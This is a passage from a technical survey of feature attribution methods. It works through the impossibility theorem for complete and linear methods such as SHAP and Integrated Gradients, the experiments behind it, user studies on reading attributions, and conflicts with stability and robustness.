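With a single feature, completeness fixes the attribution at f(0) − f(2). Both models output 0 at the input, so the attribution is −f(2). For the attribution to equal an arbitrary number φ, each model must output −φ at 2. The rising model outputs 1 at the edge of the range and must reach −φ over a distance of 1, so its slope beyond the edge must be −φ − 1. The falling model outputs −1 at the edge, so its slope must be −φ + 1.

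| Attribution φ of both models | Rising model's slope beyond 1 | Falling model's slope beyond 1 | Output of both models at the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −4 | −2 | −3 |

Integrated Gradients gives the same result. For the rising model, the average slope between 0 and 2 is half of 1 + (−φ − 1), or −φ/2, and multiplying by the difference 0 − 2 gives φ.

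Both models are simple enough for a network with three ReLU units to compute. The rising one is x − (φ + 2) × ReLU(x − 1) and the falling one is −x + (2 − φ) × ReLU(x − 1), so each has at most one kink. They also have the same outputs at the input and at the baseline, so knowing f(0) and f(2) as well as the attribution wouldn't help the user tell them apart.

Because the input lies below the baseline, a positive attribution means that the output is higher at the lower value of x. The sensible rule is therefore to conclude that the model falls when the attribution is positive and rises when it is negative. But φ is 3 for the rising model and −1 for the falling one, so the rule is wrong about both. Its true positive rate and true negative rate are both zero, which is worse than tossing a coin.

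The example also gives the exact sum of the rates for any test. Every number φ is the attribution of some rising model and of some falling model. The true positive rate is therefore the lowest value that h takes at any number, and the true negative rate is one minus the highest. They add up to

1 − (highest value of h − lowest value of h)

A user who rejects with probability 0.3 when the attribution is positive and 0.7 otherwise gets 0.3 for each rate, a total of 0.6. The total reaches 1 only if the test rejects with the same probability for every attribution, which means ignoring the attribution.

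The result depends on the user having the attribution at only one input. If the user also had the attribution at x = 0.5, completeness would require that attribution minus the one at 0 to equal f(0.5) − f(0), which is 0.5 for the rising model and −0.5 for the falling one. The user could then tell the two models apart, but could do the same without an attribution method by comparing the model's outputs at the two inputs.

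### The general theorem and its proof

The general version makes two assumptions. First, the baseline distribution must give feature j some probability of lying outside the range from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ. Second, for each of the two local behaviours, the class of models must contain models that behave this way inside the range and continue as piecewise linear functions outside it. ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption.

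Bilodeau and colleagues split the result into two theorems. According to Theorem 3.4, for any local behaviour g and any number φ, the class contains a model that behaves like g inside the range and gives feature j an attribution of φ. Theorem 3.3 is the conclusion about the two rates. The proof generalises the example:

1. Take a model that depends on feature j alone, f(z) = u(zⱼ), where u equals g inside the range. Outside the range, u is still to be chosen.
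2. The model is a sum of one-feature functions in which every function but u is zero. By linearity, feature j gets what it would get if u were the whole model, and by completeness this is u(xⱼ) minus the average of u over the baseline distribution. The same reasoning gives every other feature zero.
3. Suppose that some of the baseline values lie above the range, and call its upper edge r. (If they all lie below, use the mirror image.) Let u stay flat below the range and continue from r with slope s. The average of u over the baselines is then A + s × m. Here A is the average when s = 0, which depends only on g, and m is the average amount by which a baseline value exceeds r, counting the others as zero. The first assumption makes m greater than zero.
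4. Set s = (g(xⱼ) − A − φ) / m. The attribution of feature j is then g(xⱼ) − A − s × m, which equals φ. This proves Theorem 3.4.
5. Apply the construction twice with the same φ, once to a behaviour that satisfies the null hypothesis and once to a behaviour that satisfies the alternative. The two models have identical lists of attributions, so the test rejects with the same probability q for both. The true negative rate is at most 1 − q because of the first model, and the true positive rate is at most q because of the second. They add up to at most 1, which proves Theorem 3.3.

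In the example, m is 1 and A is the value at the edge, so the formula in the fourth step returns the two slopes from before.

The last step requires only one value of φ that is possible under both behaviours, so the conclusion also holds for many models with bounded outputs, such as probabilities, even though their attributions cannot take every value.

The proof relies on linearity less than the theorem's usual summary suggests. It uses linearity only to ensure that unused features get zero attribution, and the dummy axiom would be enough for that. The construction therefore also applies to methods that violate the full linearity axiom, such as Guided Integrated Gradients. In a model that depends on one feature, every path gives that feature the whole difference in output, so Guided Integrated Gradients also gives the two models above the same attribution.

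The first assumption matters a good deal more. If the baseline in the example were 0.5, which is inside the range, instead of 2, the rising model would get an attribution of −0.5 and the falling one +0.5, and the user could tell them apart. A developer does in effect the same thing by drawing baselines from the neighbourhood of the input, as in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*.

The share of the baseline distribution outside the range doesn't affect the theorem, but it does affect how extreme the misleading models have to be. Suppose the baseline is 0.5 with probability 0.99 and 2 with probability 0.01. The rising and falling models then need slopes of −50.5 and +50.5 beyond 1 to share an attribution of zero, compared with −1 and +1 when the baseline was always 2. A network could compute such functions, but a user who knew that the model's slopes were never that steep could rule them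 out. Misleading models can be less steep when more of the reference data lies far from the person being explained. With the marginal game, the reference data are often the whole dataset, and for most people nearly all of it lies far away in at least some features.

Tree ensembles do not literally meet the second assumption, because their outputs are piecewise constant. The same argument still works if one chooses a constant outside the range instead of a slope. If one tree's output jumps up inside the range and another's jumps down, choosing a suitable constant for each outside the range gives both the attribution φ.

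### Recourse and spurious features

Theorem 3.3 allows any pair of local behaviours that the class can extend, so the two counterfactual questions are special cases. Suppose three lenders use models that treat credit score and debt identically and differ only in the income term. With suitable constants, all three output 0.50 for the applicant with an income of 80 and 0.45 for the baseline applicant, who earns 40.

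| Income term (income in thousands) | Attribution of income | Effect of a raise of 10 | Effect of a pay cut of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 per thousand up to 60, then flat | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0025 per thousand throughout | +0.10 | +0.025 | −0.025 |
| 0.005 per thousand up to 70, then falling at the same rate | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

As with the original loan model, every complete and linear method returns +0.10, +0.05 and −0.10 for income, credit score and debt in all three cases. An applicant looking for recourse wants to know whether the output is higher on average just above their present income than just below it. The answer is yes for the second lender and no for the third, but the attributions are the same for both. For recourse, then, the true positive rate and the true negative rate add up to at most 1.

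For spurious features the null hypothesis is that the output does not vary with the feature inside the range, and the alternative is that it varies by at least some amount ε. The first lender satisfies the null hypothesis for incomes between 70 and 90, and the second satisfies the alternative with ε = 0.05. (The formal definition in the paper compares the level of the output with a threshold, not its change. Since the theorem allows any two behaviours, the conclusion is the same for both versions.)

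An attribution can be zero for a feature that matters near the input, or large for one that doesn't. In the rising model with φ = 0, raising the feature from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, but the attribution is zero because the output then returns to its starting value at the baseline. If the feature were the brightness of a hospital watermark on an X-ray, an auditor who trusted this attribution would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the watermark. If the model is instead flat from −1 to 1 and has slope −φ beyond, the feature gets an attribution of φ, however large φ is, even though it has no effect near the input.

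By the dummy axiom, a non-zero attribution still proves that the model uses the feature somewhere. It does not prove that the model is sensitive to the feature near x. Bilodeau and colleagues show that an attribution can be zero when the model is locally sensitive to the feature, and non-zero when it is not.

This one-sided inference also shows a limitation of the worst-case rates. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the model ignores the feature everywhere, and the user rejects it whenever the attribution is not exactly zero. The worst-case true negative rate is 1, and the worst-case true positive rate is 0, because a model can use the feature and still give it zero attribution, as in the watermark example. The sum is 1, the same as for a user who never rejects anything. Yet the first user would detect most features that a model uses, since exact cancellation is rare, and would never raise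 a false alarm. A sum of 1 means that no guarantee is available for every model, but the attribution can still be informative.

### Why the gradient can do better

The gradients of the rising and falling models at 0 are +1 and −1, whatever φ is, so a user who looked at the sign of the gradient would be right about both. The gradient at x depends only on the model's values arbitrarily close to x, so the slope beyond the edge cannot affect it. The gradient is not complete, so the proof above does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can distinguish such behaviours perfectly when the neighbourhood is small enough. Shrinking the neighbourhood does not help Integrated Gradients or SHAP, because a baseline outside the larger neighbourhood is also outside the smaller one.

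So the simplest method, which the axioms of 2017 had ruled out, can answer a question that the methods satisfying those axioms cannot. But it can do so only in a "small enough" neighbourhood, and in the proof the size of that neighbourhood is chosen after the model. If a given model has a positive slope at x, then in some neighbourhood its output is higher above x than below it. A user who has to fix the range first, because the applicant might get a raise of 10, has no such assurance.

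Consider f(x) = −x + 0.02 × sin(100x). Its slope at 0 is −1 + 2 = 1, which would normally indicate that the model rises. But the output stays within 0.02 of −x, so it falls overall between −1 and 1. Replacing 0.02 and 100 with 0.002 and 1,000 makes the ripple smaller and leaves the slope at 0 unchanged. For any fixed range around 0, some model of this kind therefore falls overall even though its gradient at 0 is positive. Over a class that contains all such models, a test based on the gradient also has rates that add up to at most 1.

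*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise with a different criterion. The user already knows which class the model belongs to and what it outputs at x. An explanation is informative if learning it makes the set of models that remain possible less complex, not merely smaller. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. On linear models the gradient is highly informative, since the output and the gradient at one point determine the whole function. On the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, it is not informative at all. The proof takes any function in the class and alters it in a tiny region around x to give it the required gradient, without changing its value at the other sample points. The gradient is also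 uninformative on the class of functions that stay within a small distance of a linear one, like the ripple above.

Günther and colleagues find that gradients become informative again on classes where slopes and curvature are low. To see over what distance the gradient is reliable, suppose the model's slope at x is c and changes by at most M per unit of distance. Then f(x + t) − f(x − t) differs from 2ct by at most Mt². Averaging over t from 0 to δ, the mean output above x minus the mean output below it differs from cδ by at most Mδ²/3. So the sign of the gradient is a correct guide to recourse whenever δ is less than 3|c|/M. For the ripple, M is 200 and c is 1, so this is guaranteed only for δ below 0.015.

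The same limit on curvature may not help a complete method. The functions sin(πx/2) and −sin(πx/2) are smooth, and both are zero at 0 and at 2, so a complete method with a baseline of 2 gives both an attribution of zero at x = 0. Their slopes there are about +1.57 and −1.57, M is about 2.47, and the gradient gives the right direction for any range up to 1.9 on either side. Abrupt changes close to the input can mislead a user of the gradient, while gentle changes can mislead a user of a complete method if the baseline is far enough from the input.

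A ReLU network is linear in a small region around almost every input, so the gradient gives the exact effect of any change within that region. But the region may be much smaller than any change a person would think of making.

### What the theorem covers

The conclusion fails if the class contains only linear models. In a linear model, feature j's attribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between xⱼ and the baseline average, so a user who knows that average can divide by the difference to recover the coefficient. The division is necessary because the attribution and the coefficient can have opposite signs. In the loan model, an applicant with a debt of 5 gets an attribution of +0.05 for debt against the baseline of 10, although more debt lowers the output. If the applicant's debt equals the baseline average, the difference is zero and the user can't recover the coefficient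 this way.

Knowing that the models are monotone helps with only one of the two questions. Requiring lenders to use models in which income never lowers the output rules out the third lender in the table, so a raise can't hurt the applicant. But the first two lenders' models are both monotone, so the applicant still can't tell from an attribution of +0.10 whether a raise would have any effect.

The theorem does not cover conditional SHAP, which is not linear even in the weak sense when features are dependent. But when features are independent, conditional SHAP equals marginal SHAP and so fails in the same way. With a single feature, there is nothing to condition on, and the two-slope models get the same attribution in either game.

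The theorem is restricted to continuous features, or discrete ones with enough values, because the model needs a value outside the comparison at which its output can vary. An on/off feature has only the two values being compared. If a model depends on that feature alone, its attribution has the same sign as the effect of switching it on, or the opposite sign if it is currently off. With the values low, medium and high, a person at low may wonder about medium. The model's output at high can then be anything, and if some of the baselines have the value high, that output can bring the attribution to any number. When features interact, attributions for on/off features can also mislead, as they did for the two trial criteria with cancelling effects, but showing this takes a different argument.

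The theorem concerns counterfactual changes within a range that excludes some of the baselines. It does not cover what would happen if the feature were set to its baseline value. In the two-slope models, f(0) − f(2) is the exact answer to that question, and φ is correct in both. But this does not help the loan applicant, who wants to know the effect of a raise.

Both rates are worst cases over the class. Bilodeau and colleagues write on their poster that for every model a test gets right, there is an equally simple one it gets wrong. This does not establish how often a test is wrong about the models people actually train, which they investigated separately with an average-case result and experiments on real data.

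### How later papers report it

The theorem limits what a user can infer from a complete and linear method, but some later papers describe it as a conflict between axioms. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that Bilodeau and colleagues "prove that completeness and linearity cannot coexist". Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP have both properties, and the theorem would apply to nothing if no method did. Caraker and colleagues' own result is a conflict, but it concerns feature rankings when a model is retrained, and by "complete" they mean that the ranking puts every feature in order.

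*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) has a theorem about attributions for simple functions with one group of correlated features. It contrasts this with Bilodeau and colleagues' result, which it describes as applying to complex functions with many linear pieces and as offering no clear suggestion of what to do instead. Neither description fits well. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem requires a rich class of models, but the individual models on which the methods fail may have a single kink. They also prove that a user who can query the model repeatedly can answer these questions directly.

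In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) correctly state the theorem as a limit on what complete and linear methods reveal about local counterfactual behaviour. They propose a method for finding which internal components of a language model matter for a task, and give two reasons why the theorem doesn't apply to it. The first is that the method learns only an ordering of the components. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the ordering unchanged, but completeness requires the scores to have a particular sum.

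This reason is weak by itself. Someone who computed SHAP values and reported only their order would gain nothing, because any test that uses the order also uses the values, so Theorem 3.3 covers it. Arora and colleagues' second reason, which they call more substantive, is that their method gets its ordering in a different way. They train it to minimise a loss that the user chooses, optimising directly for the task as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended. This exempts the method from the theorem, but that removes only one proof of failure, and the case for the method depends on how well it performs on the task.

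Some related axioms do conflict, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves several such conflicts. The simplest arises if completeness has no baseline and requires the attributions to sum to f(x). A constant model that always outputs 5 depends on no feature, so every attribution must be zero, but their sum must be 5. Another conflict is closer to the subject of Theorem 3.3. A user who wants to detect spurious features would like a local version of the dummy axiom, under which a feature gets zero if the output does not vary with it near x. This axiom conflicts with completeness with a fixed baseline. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and its output is flat above 60. For an applicant who earns 80, the local axiom gives income zero, and the other features get zero because the model ignores them, but with a baseline of 40 the attributions must sum to 0.10.

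## How often the failure occurs in practice

The theorem describes only the worst case, and training may never produce the models on which a test does worst. The rising and falling functions shared an attribution because someone chose their outer slopes to make them do so. If trained networks behave far from the input much as they do near it, attributions could usually be a good guide to local behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues responded to this objection with a calculation for a random family of models and with experiments on trained networks.

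### Random polynomials

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how often the failure occurs for a one-feature model, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a comes from a standard normal distribution. The user infers the sign of the slope at x = 1 from the sign of the attribution there. For a complete and linear method, this inference is wrong with probability between 0.25 and 0.5.

The exact probability depends on the exponent and the baseline. Take n = 2 and a baseline of −½:

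1. The slope at 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above ½.
2. By completeness, the attribution is f(1) − f(−½) = (a − 1) − (a/4 + ½) = 0.75a − 1.5, which is positive when a is above 2.
3. The signs therefore disagree when a lies between ½ and 2. A standard normal variable does so with probability 0.97725 − 0.69146, or 0.2858.

With the same baseline, the probability is 0.28 for n = 3 and approaches 0.43 as n grows. With a baseline of 0 and n = 2, it is 0.15, so the lower limit of 0.25 holds only for suitable baselines.

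The sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for 29% of these models. A user who ignored the attribution and always answered "falling" would do almost as well: the slope is negative for 69% of the models, so that user would be wrong for 31%. The sign of the attribution identifies only 7% of the rising models.

However, the calculation covers only a user who reads the sign. The attribution 0.75a − 1.5 reveals a exactly, so someone who knew the family of models could choose a better threshold than zero:

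| Conclude "rising" if the attribution is above | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| −0.75 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| −1.125 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −1.5 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

These rates are averages over the family, unlike the worst-case rates in the theorem. The average-case result also rules out only the most natural way of reading the attribution, not every way as the theorem does. Nobody knows whether trained networks resemble polynomials with normal coefficients, so the experiments are more important.

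### Eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues trained a neural network ten times on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They computed SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME at 20 test inputs. They evaluated these methods on the theorem's two questions, whether the output rises or falls with a feature and whether it varies with the feature at all. To find the correct answers, they perturbed the feature by 10% of its range and observed the network's output.

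Retraining matters because ten networks that predict about equally well may respond differently to the same applicant's income, and the user has to be able to tell from the attribution which kind of network they have.

For each method, the researchers turned the attributions into tests by trying 40 thresholds, as in the table above. Plotting the true positive rate and true negative rate at each threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how much one rate falls as the other rises. Random guessing lies on the diagonal where the two rates add up to 1. A good method's curve bends away from the diagonal towards the corner where both rates are 1.

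This test is more lenient than the polynomial calculation, since a method scores well if any threshold works, even one that a user could not find. In the polynomial example, the ROC curve would reach the corner although the sign of the attribution is nearly useless. A curve close to the diagonal therefore shows a more serious failure than misleading signs, because the attributions are uninformative at every threshold.

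The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed near the diagonal almost everywhere. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On the image data, every method was close to chance.

Bilodeau and colleagues also plotted the accuracy of the tests, which exceeded 0.5 in some cases. They point out that guessing can exceed 0.5 too when one answer is more common than the other. If the output rises in 80% of cases, always answering "rising" has an accuracy of 0.8. The tests were no more accurate than this kind of guessing.

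### How much the experiments prove

The tabular results are good evidence against the first objection. Nobody designed these networks to make SHAP fail, and the local methods sometimes succeeded on the same networks and questions, so the questions were answerable.

The image results are harder to interpret. The features were single pixels, but few people who look at an attribution map want to know the effect of making one pixel 10% brighter. They want to know about a lesion or a watermark, which covers many pixels. The gradient's failure is also surprising, because the gradient answers both questions correctly in a small enough neighbourhood. Perhaps 10% of a pixel's range was too large a change for these networks, or the effect of a single pixel was too small to classify reliably. Either way, every method failed this test, so it is not evidence that SHAP and Integrated Gradients are worse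 than the others.

Ten networks and 20 inputs make 200 cases for a given feature. If the cases were independent and split evenly between the two answers, the standard error of each rate would be about 0.05. The same 20 inputs recur for all ten networks, so the cases are not independent and the real uncertainty is probably larger. The experiments could detect a method that was right most of the time but could easily miss one slightly better than chance. The results also appear as curves without summary scores, such as the area under each curve, so readers have to judge by eye how close the curves are to the diagonal.

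The networks were small by current standards, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. A larger network can represent more complicated functions, so its behaviour near the input can differ more from its behaviour far away, but training may also favour smoother functions in larger networks.

The tasks favour local methods because the questions were about the model's behaviour near the input, which is what the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME examine. SHAP and Integrated Gradients might have done better on questions about what happens when a feature takes its baseline value.

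### Tests since 2024

As of October 2026, there appears to be no direct replication of the eight-dataset experiment and no published rebuttal of the theorem. The closest later test is in *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025), which uses a synthetic medical example with three groups of patients. In the first dataset, the outcome for every group was X₁ + 0.2X₂. In the second, the researchers changed the formula for one group only, to X₁ − 0.05X₁X₂. They explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of a different group, where the model's behaviour was meant to be the same in both datasets.

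SHAP's attribution for X₂ changed from positive to negative, and its attribution for X₁ increased. LIME's attributions were more stable. The pattern was much the same when exact formulas replaced the trained networks, so errors in training can't explain it. So a patient could receive a different explanation because the model treats other patients differently. This is the mechanism behind the theorem, but one patient in one synthetic example doesn't show how often it matters.

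SHAP looks much better in other results from the same paper. Gajewski and colleagues compared eight versions of three methods on handwritten digits, wine quality and Parkinson's disease data, using standard metrics of faithfulness. These metrics generally remove or alter features and check whether the output changes as the attributions imply. The table gives the range of average ranks for each method across three such metrics, where 1 is best and 8 is worst. The last column is for versions of these metrics labelled "black", which presumably replace removed features with zeros.

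| Method | Three faithfulness metrics | The same metrics, "black" versions |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, reference values from the data | 2.0–2.1 | 5.4–6.6 |
| Kernel SHAP, baseline of zero | 5.6–6.5 | 3.8–4.0 |
| VARSHAP | 2.5–3.4 | 4.5–5.8 |
| LIME | 5.6–7.5 | 3.0–4.0 |

Kernel SHAP with reference values from the data ranks first on all three metrics, but last or second to last on their "black" versions. Kernel SHAP with a baseline of zero improves when the metric also uses zeros. A metric that removes features needs its own rule for what replaces them, and methods with a similar rule seem to score better. A high faithfulness score may therefore reflect only this similarity, and it does not contradict the finding that SHAP fails on local questions.

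Gajewski and colleagues propose VARSHAP, which keeps the Shapley formula but changes the payoff. It adds random noise to the input values of the absent features and measures how much fixing a feature reduces the variance of the output. This makes the method mostly local and helps show whether the model uses a feature near the input. For a linear model, a feature's attribution is minus its squared coefficient times the variance of the noise, so f = x and f = −x get the same attribution. The method therefore does not help with recourse, since an applicant would learn that income matters but not whether to earn more or less.

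Two more studies show that the size of an attribution can be a poor guide for other reasons. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) used synthetic data with known features, including some with a steady linear effect, one with a symmetric effect, a pair that interact and a correlated proxy. It ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value, then fitted a linear model to the black-box output to see which had a clear direction. Over 100 repetitions, the linear model always recovered the correct sign for the features with a steady linear effect. But many of the features that SHAP ranked highest had no clear direction, so whether a person should raise or lower one of them depends on its current value for that person.

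For images, *Feature salience* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based form of SHAP, LRP and deconvolution on pictures with and without a watermark, and on darkened and brightened pictures. It concludes that salience, not informativeness for the task, drives the explanations. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline clearly has this bias, because it multiplies the average slope by the pixel's brightness. For the same average slope, a pixel with brightness 0.9 gets nine times the attribution of one with brightness 0.1. An auditor looking for a watermark cares about a visible region rather than a single pixel, so this study is closer to practice than the pixel experiments.

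Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP is not informative, by their definition, on the class of decision trees. This matters because explaining tree-based models is one of the most common uses of SHAP. But like the original theorem, the result is about a whole class of functions, so the same objection applies.

### Was it the right question?

The second objection is that SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare an input with a baseline, so nobody should expect them to describe small changes around the input. On this view, the theorem proves that these methods fail at a task they were never meant for.

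For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the attributions are (½, ½) with a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) with a baseline of (1, 0). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats such a pair as valid answers to different questions. In the second comparison, x₁ equals its baseline value, so its attribution is zero. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) similarly describes the various formulations of Shapley values as not interchangeable, because each has its own assumptions about the data and the intended use.

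An example from *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), which studies people who change their features in response to an explanation, makes clear what the comparison does and doesn't provide. The model is x₁ − x₂², and the person being scored has x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 4. The slope in x₂ is −8, so raising x₂ lowers the score. The attribution of x₂ is −4² plus the population average of x₂²:

| Distribution of x₂ in the population | Average of x₂² | Attribution of x₂ | Slope in x₂ |
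|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 2 to 5 | 13 | −3 | −8 |
| Uniform from 2 to 8 | 28 | +12 | −8 |

Both attributions are correct as comparisons. The model is the same in both cases, but this person's x₂ lowers their score by 3 points relative to the average in the first population and raises it by 12 in the second. Someone who took the +12 as a reason to raise x₂ would lower their score.

One response is to choose a baseline that fits the question. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes a variant called Counterfactual Shapley, whose baselines are inputs with a different outcome, chosen separately for each person. For the loan applicant who needs 0.55, one such baseline is the same applicant with a debt of 15 instead of 20. Debt then gets an attribution of −0.05 and everything else gets zero. This is useful to the applicant, but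 the lender has to find the successful application first, and could then tell the applicant to pay off 5 without computing attributions. The attributions are more useful when the successful application differs in several features and someone wants to know which changes matter most.

The defence works for users who want a comparison with a baseline and know which baseline the method uses. Bilodeau and colleagues reply that users want other things too, and that a method cannot be judged until someone has defined the task. If people regularly use attributions to decide what to change, it doesn't help them much that the methods were designed for another purpose.

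### How people read the scores

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. They showed each person three kinds of explanation for a neural network's credit score, including a chart of SHAP values. They then asked which features mattered most, whether a feature had helped or hurt the score, what would happen if a feature increased, and what the applicant could change to raise the score. The participants were supposed to answer from one explanation at a time.

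All nine participants correctly used the SHAP values for the first two questions. For the third, four assumed that the sign and size of an attribution showed what changing the feature would do. Three used the signs as advice about what to change. One participant reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". This reasoning fails for the loan applicant's debt, which contributed −0.10 because it was high.

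Nine people are too few to estimate how common the mistake is, and the interviewers invited it by asking a question that the chart could not answer. Five of the nine did not interpret the SHAP values in this way when asked about direction. However, an earlier user study, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), also found that people infer information that explanations do not contain. The problem is not confined to lay people either, as Xuan and colleagues cite work by Kaur and colleagues, who found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists. Researchers also made the mistaken inference that Bilodeau and colleagues give as an example, which was about near-zero Shapley values in the cancer-trial study.

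People who know the field may also gain little from attributions when predicting a model's behaviour. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) gave saliency maps to users familiar with machine learning and asked them to choose between models and predict how a model would respond to changed inputs. It found no evidence that the maps helped. The sample was too small to rule out a slight benefit.

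Giving people more explanations did not reliably correct the mistake. Xuan and colleagues showed participants all three explanations together, including one that answered the question about direction by plotting how the score changes as each feature varies. Participants often kept to the explanation they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already believed. The researchers then built a chatbot that points out when an explanation can't answer a question, explains why, and offers one that can. In an online study with 316 participants, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

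Some practitioners consider this kind of criticism excessive. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on a method until researchers have defined exactly what it measures. The post accepts many of the criticisms, mostly as guidance for research. Its argument is reasonable when developers use SHAP to look for faults and then check them by running the model. It is much weaker for a rejected loan applicant, who has only the SHAP chart and cannot run the lender's model to find out whether earning more would help.

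## Clashes with robustness and stability

Two applicants with similar finances may expect similar explanations, and a lender that retrains its model every month may expect its report on the most important features to stay much the same. Theorems published since 2019 show that this kind of stability can be incompatible with completeness, with useful advice about what to change, and with a ranking of features that matches the model.

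### Completeness against weak dependence

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. The loan model has two regions, incomes below 60 and incomes above 60. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, consider attributions that are the same for every input in a region, a property they call weak dependence. This seems reasonable because the model applies the same linear formula to everyone in a region. The gradient satisfies weak dependence because a linear function has the same slopes everywhere.

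Completeness rules out attributions that stay fixed throughout a region. The loan applicant has a debt of 20, and another applicant has the same income and credit score but a debt of 5. Both earn more than 60, so they are in the same region, but their outputs are 0.50 and 0.65. Their attributions relative to the typical applicant, whose output is 0.45, must add up to 0.05 and 0.20, so they cannot be the same. The same conflict arises in any model whose output varies within a region.

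Srinivas and Fleuret prove a more general result by using a weaker notion of completeness. It requires only that some fixed rule can recover f(x) from the attributions and x, so the attributions need not add up to any particular value. This is easier for the gradient to satisfy, since the rule can multiply each slope by the feature's value and add up the results. But the gradient is 1 for both f(x) = x and f(x) = x + 1, so no rule can recover both outputs from the gradient and x.

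The proof generalises this by counting. A linear function of D features is defined by D + 1 numbers (D slopes and a constant), but an attribution has only D. Two different linear functions must therefore share an attribution, and the rule cannot return the right output for both throughout the region. The argument is much the same with a baseline. ReLU networks without constant terms (biases) are one exception, because the slopes alone determine their output.

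The counting step needs an assumption that the paper leaves out, and requiring the attributions to vary continuously with the weights would be enough. Without such an assumption, a list of D numbers could encode all D + 1, because one real number can encode two, for example by interleaving their decimal digits. An attribution that relied on this encoding would be undesirable anyway.

Srinivas and Fleuret also show what the conflict does to Integrated Gradients. Their example function jumps to zero when only one feature exceeds 1, which no ReLU network can do, but a continuous function gives the same numbers:

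f = x₁ + 2 × ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2 × ReLU(x₂ − 1)

When both features are below 1, their slopes are 1 and 3. When both are above 1, the slopes are 3 and 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients returns:

| Input | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Slopes at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 and 1 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 3 and 1 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | 3 and 1 |

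All three inputs lie in the same region, yet the order of the two features reverses. Srinivas and Fleuret call the first two rows counter-intuitive because the output is always more sensitive to x₁. The results are counter-intuitive only if one reads the attributions as sensitivities. The function is a sum of one-feature functions, so each attribution is the amount that feature added on the way from the baseline. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1.5 adds 3.5.

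Weak dependence also differs from robustness. The gradient for income is 0.005 for an applicant who earns 59 and zero for one who earns 61. It is constant within each region, as weak dependence requires, but jumps at the border. With a baseline of 40, the Integrated Gradients attributions for these two applicants are +0.095 and +0.10. These attributions vary continuously across the border, but they also vary within the lower region, which violates weak dependence.

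### Full-gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret's way out is to return more than D numbers. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, from which it follows that the output equals the slopes times the features, added up. A bias behaves like the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Treating every bias this way gives

f(x) = Σᵢ (slope in feature i) × xᵢ + Σₖ (slope in bias k) × (value of bias k)

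The full-gradient consists of the model's gradient with respect to the features and, for each bias, the product of that bias and the model's gradient with respect to it. These values are constant within each linear region, so they satisfy weak dependence. Multiplying each feature by its gradient and adding all the results to the bias products gives f(x) exactly.

For the loan applicant, the first sum is gradient times input, or 0.15, and the biases account for the other 0.35 of the output. Most of that 0.35 is the 0.30 that gradient times input left unexplained. The full-gradient attributes this 0.30 to a constant in the network and none of it to income.

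The way the developer builds the network determines which constant gets the 0.35. The developer can write the capped income as 60 − ReLU(60 − income) or as income − ReLU(income − 60). In the first version, all of it belongs to the final constant. In the second, 0.05 belongs to the final constant and 0.30 to the bias inside the ReLU. The total is the same in both, so the full-gradient as a whole is implementation invariant, but its shares for individual neurons are not.

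Scores for a network's biases are of little use to an applicant, or to a doctor who wants a picture of what mattered in a scan. For image classifiers, Srinivas and Fleuret therefore combine the input and bias parts into one map, called FullGrad, by taking absolute values, rescaling them and adding up the layers. The map again has one number per pixel, so the theorem applies to it, as they acknowledge. In their tests on photographs, blacking out the pixels with the lowest scores changed the output of an ImageNet classifier less with FullGrad than with the other methods they compared. But FullGrad did badly at a task with handwritten digits, where the aim was to turn an 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels. Dropping the absolute values fixed that but made the results on photographs worse. They advise practitioners to choose the processing according to the metric that matters for their application,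 which is sensible but leaves the map without a general justification.

### Recourse against robustness

Robustness requires that a small change in the input cause only a small change in the attribution. This is appealing where people act on explanations, since similar people should get similar advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023) that no attribution method can both be robust and always give useful advice.

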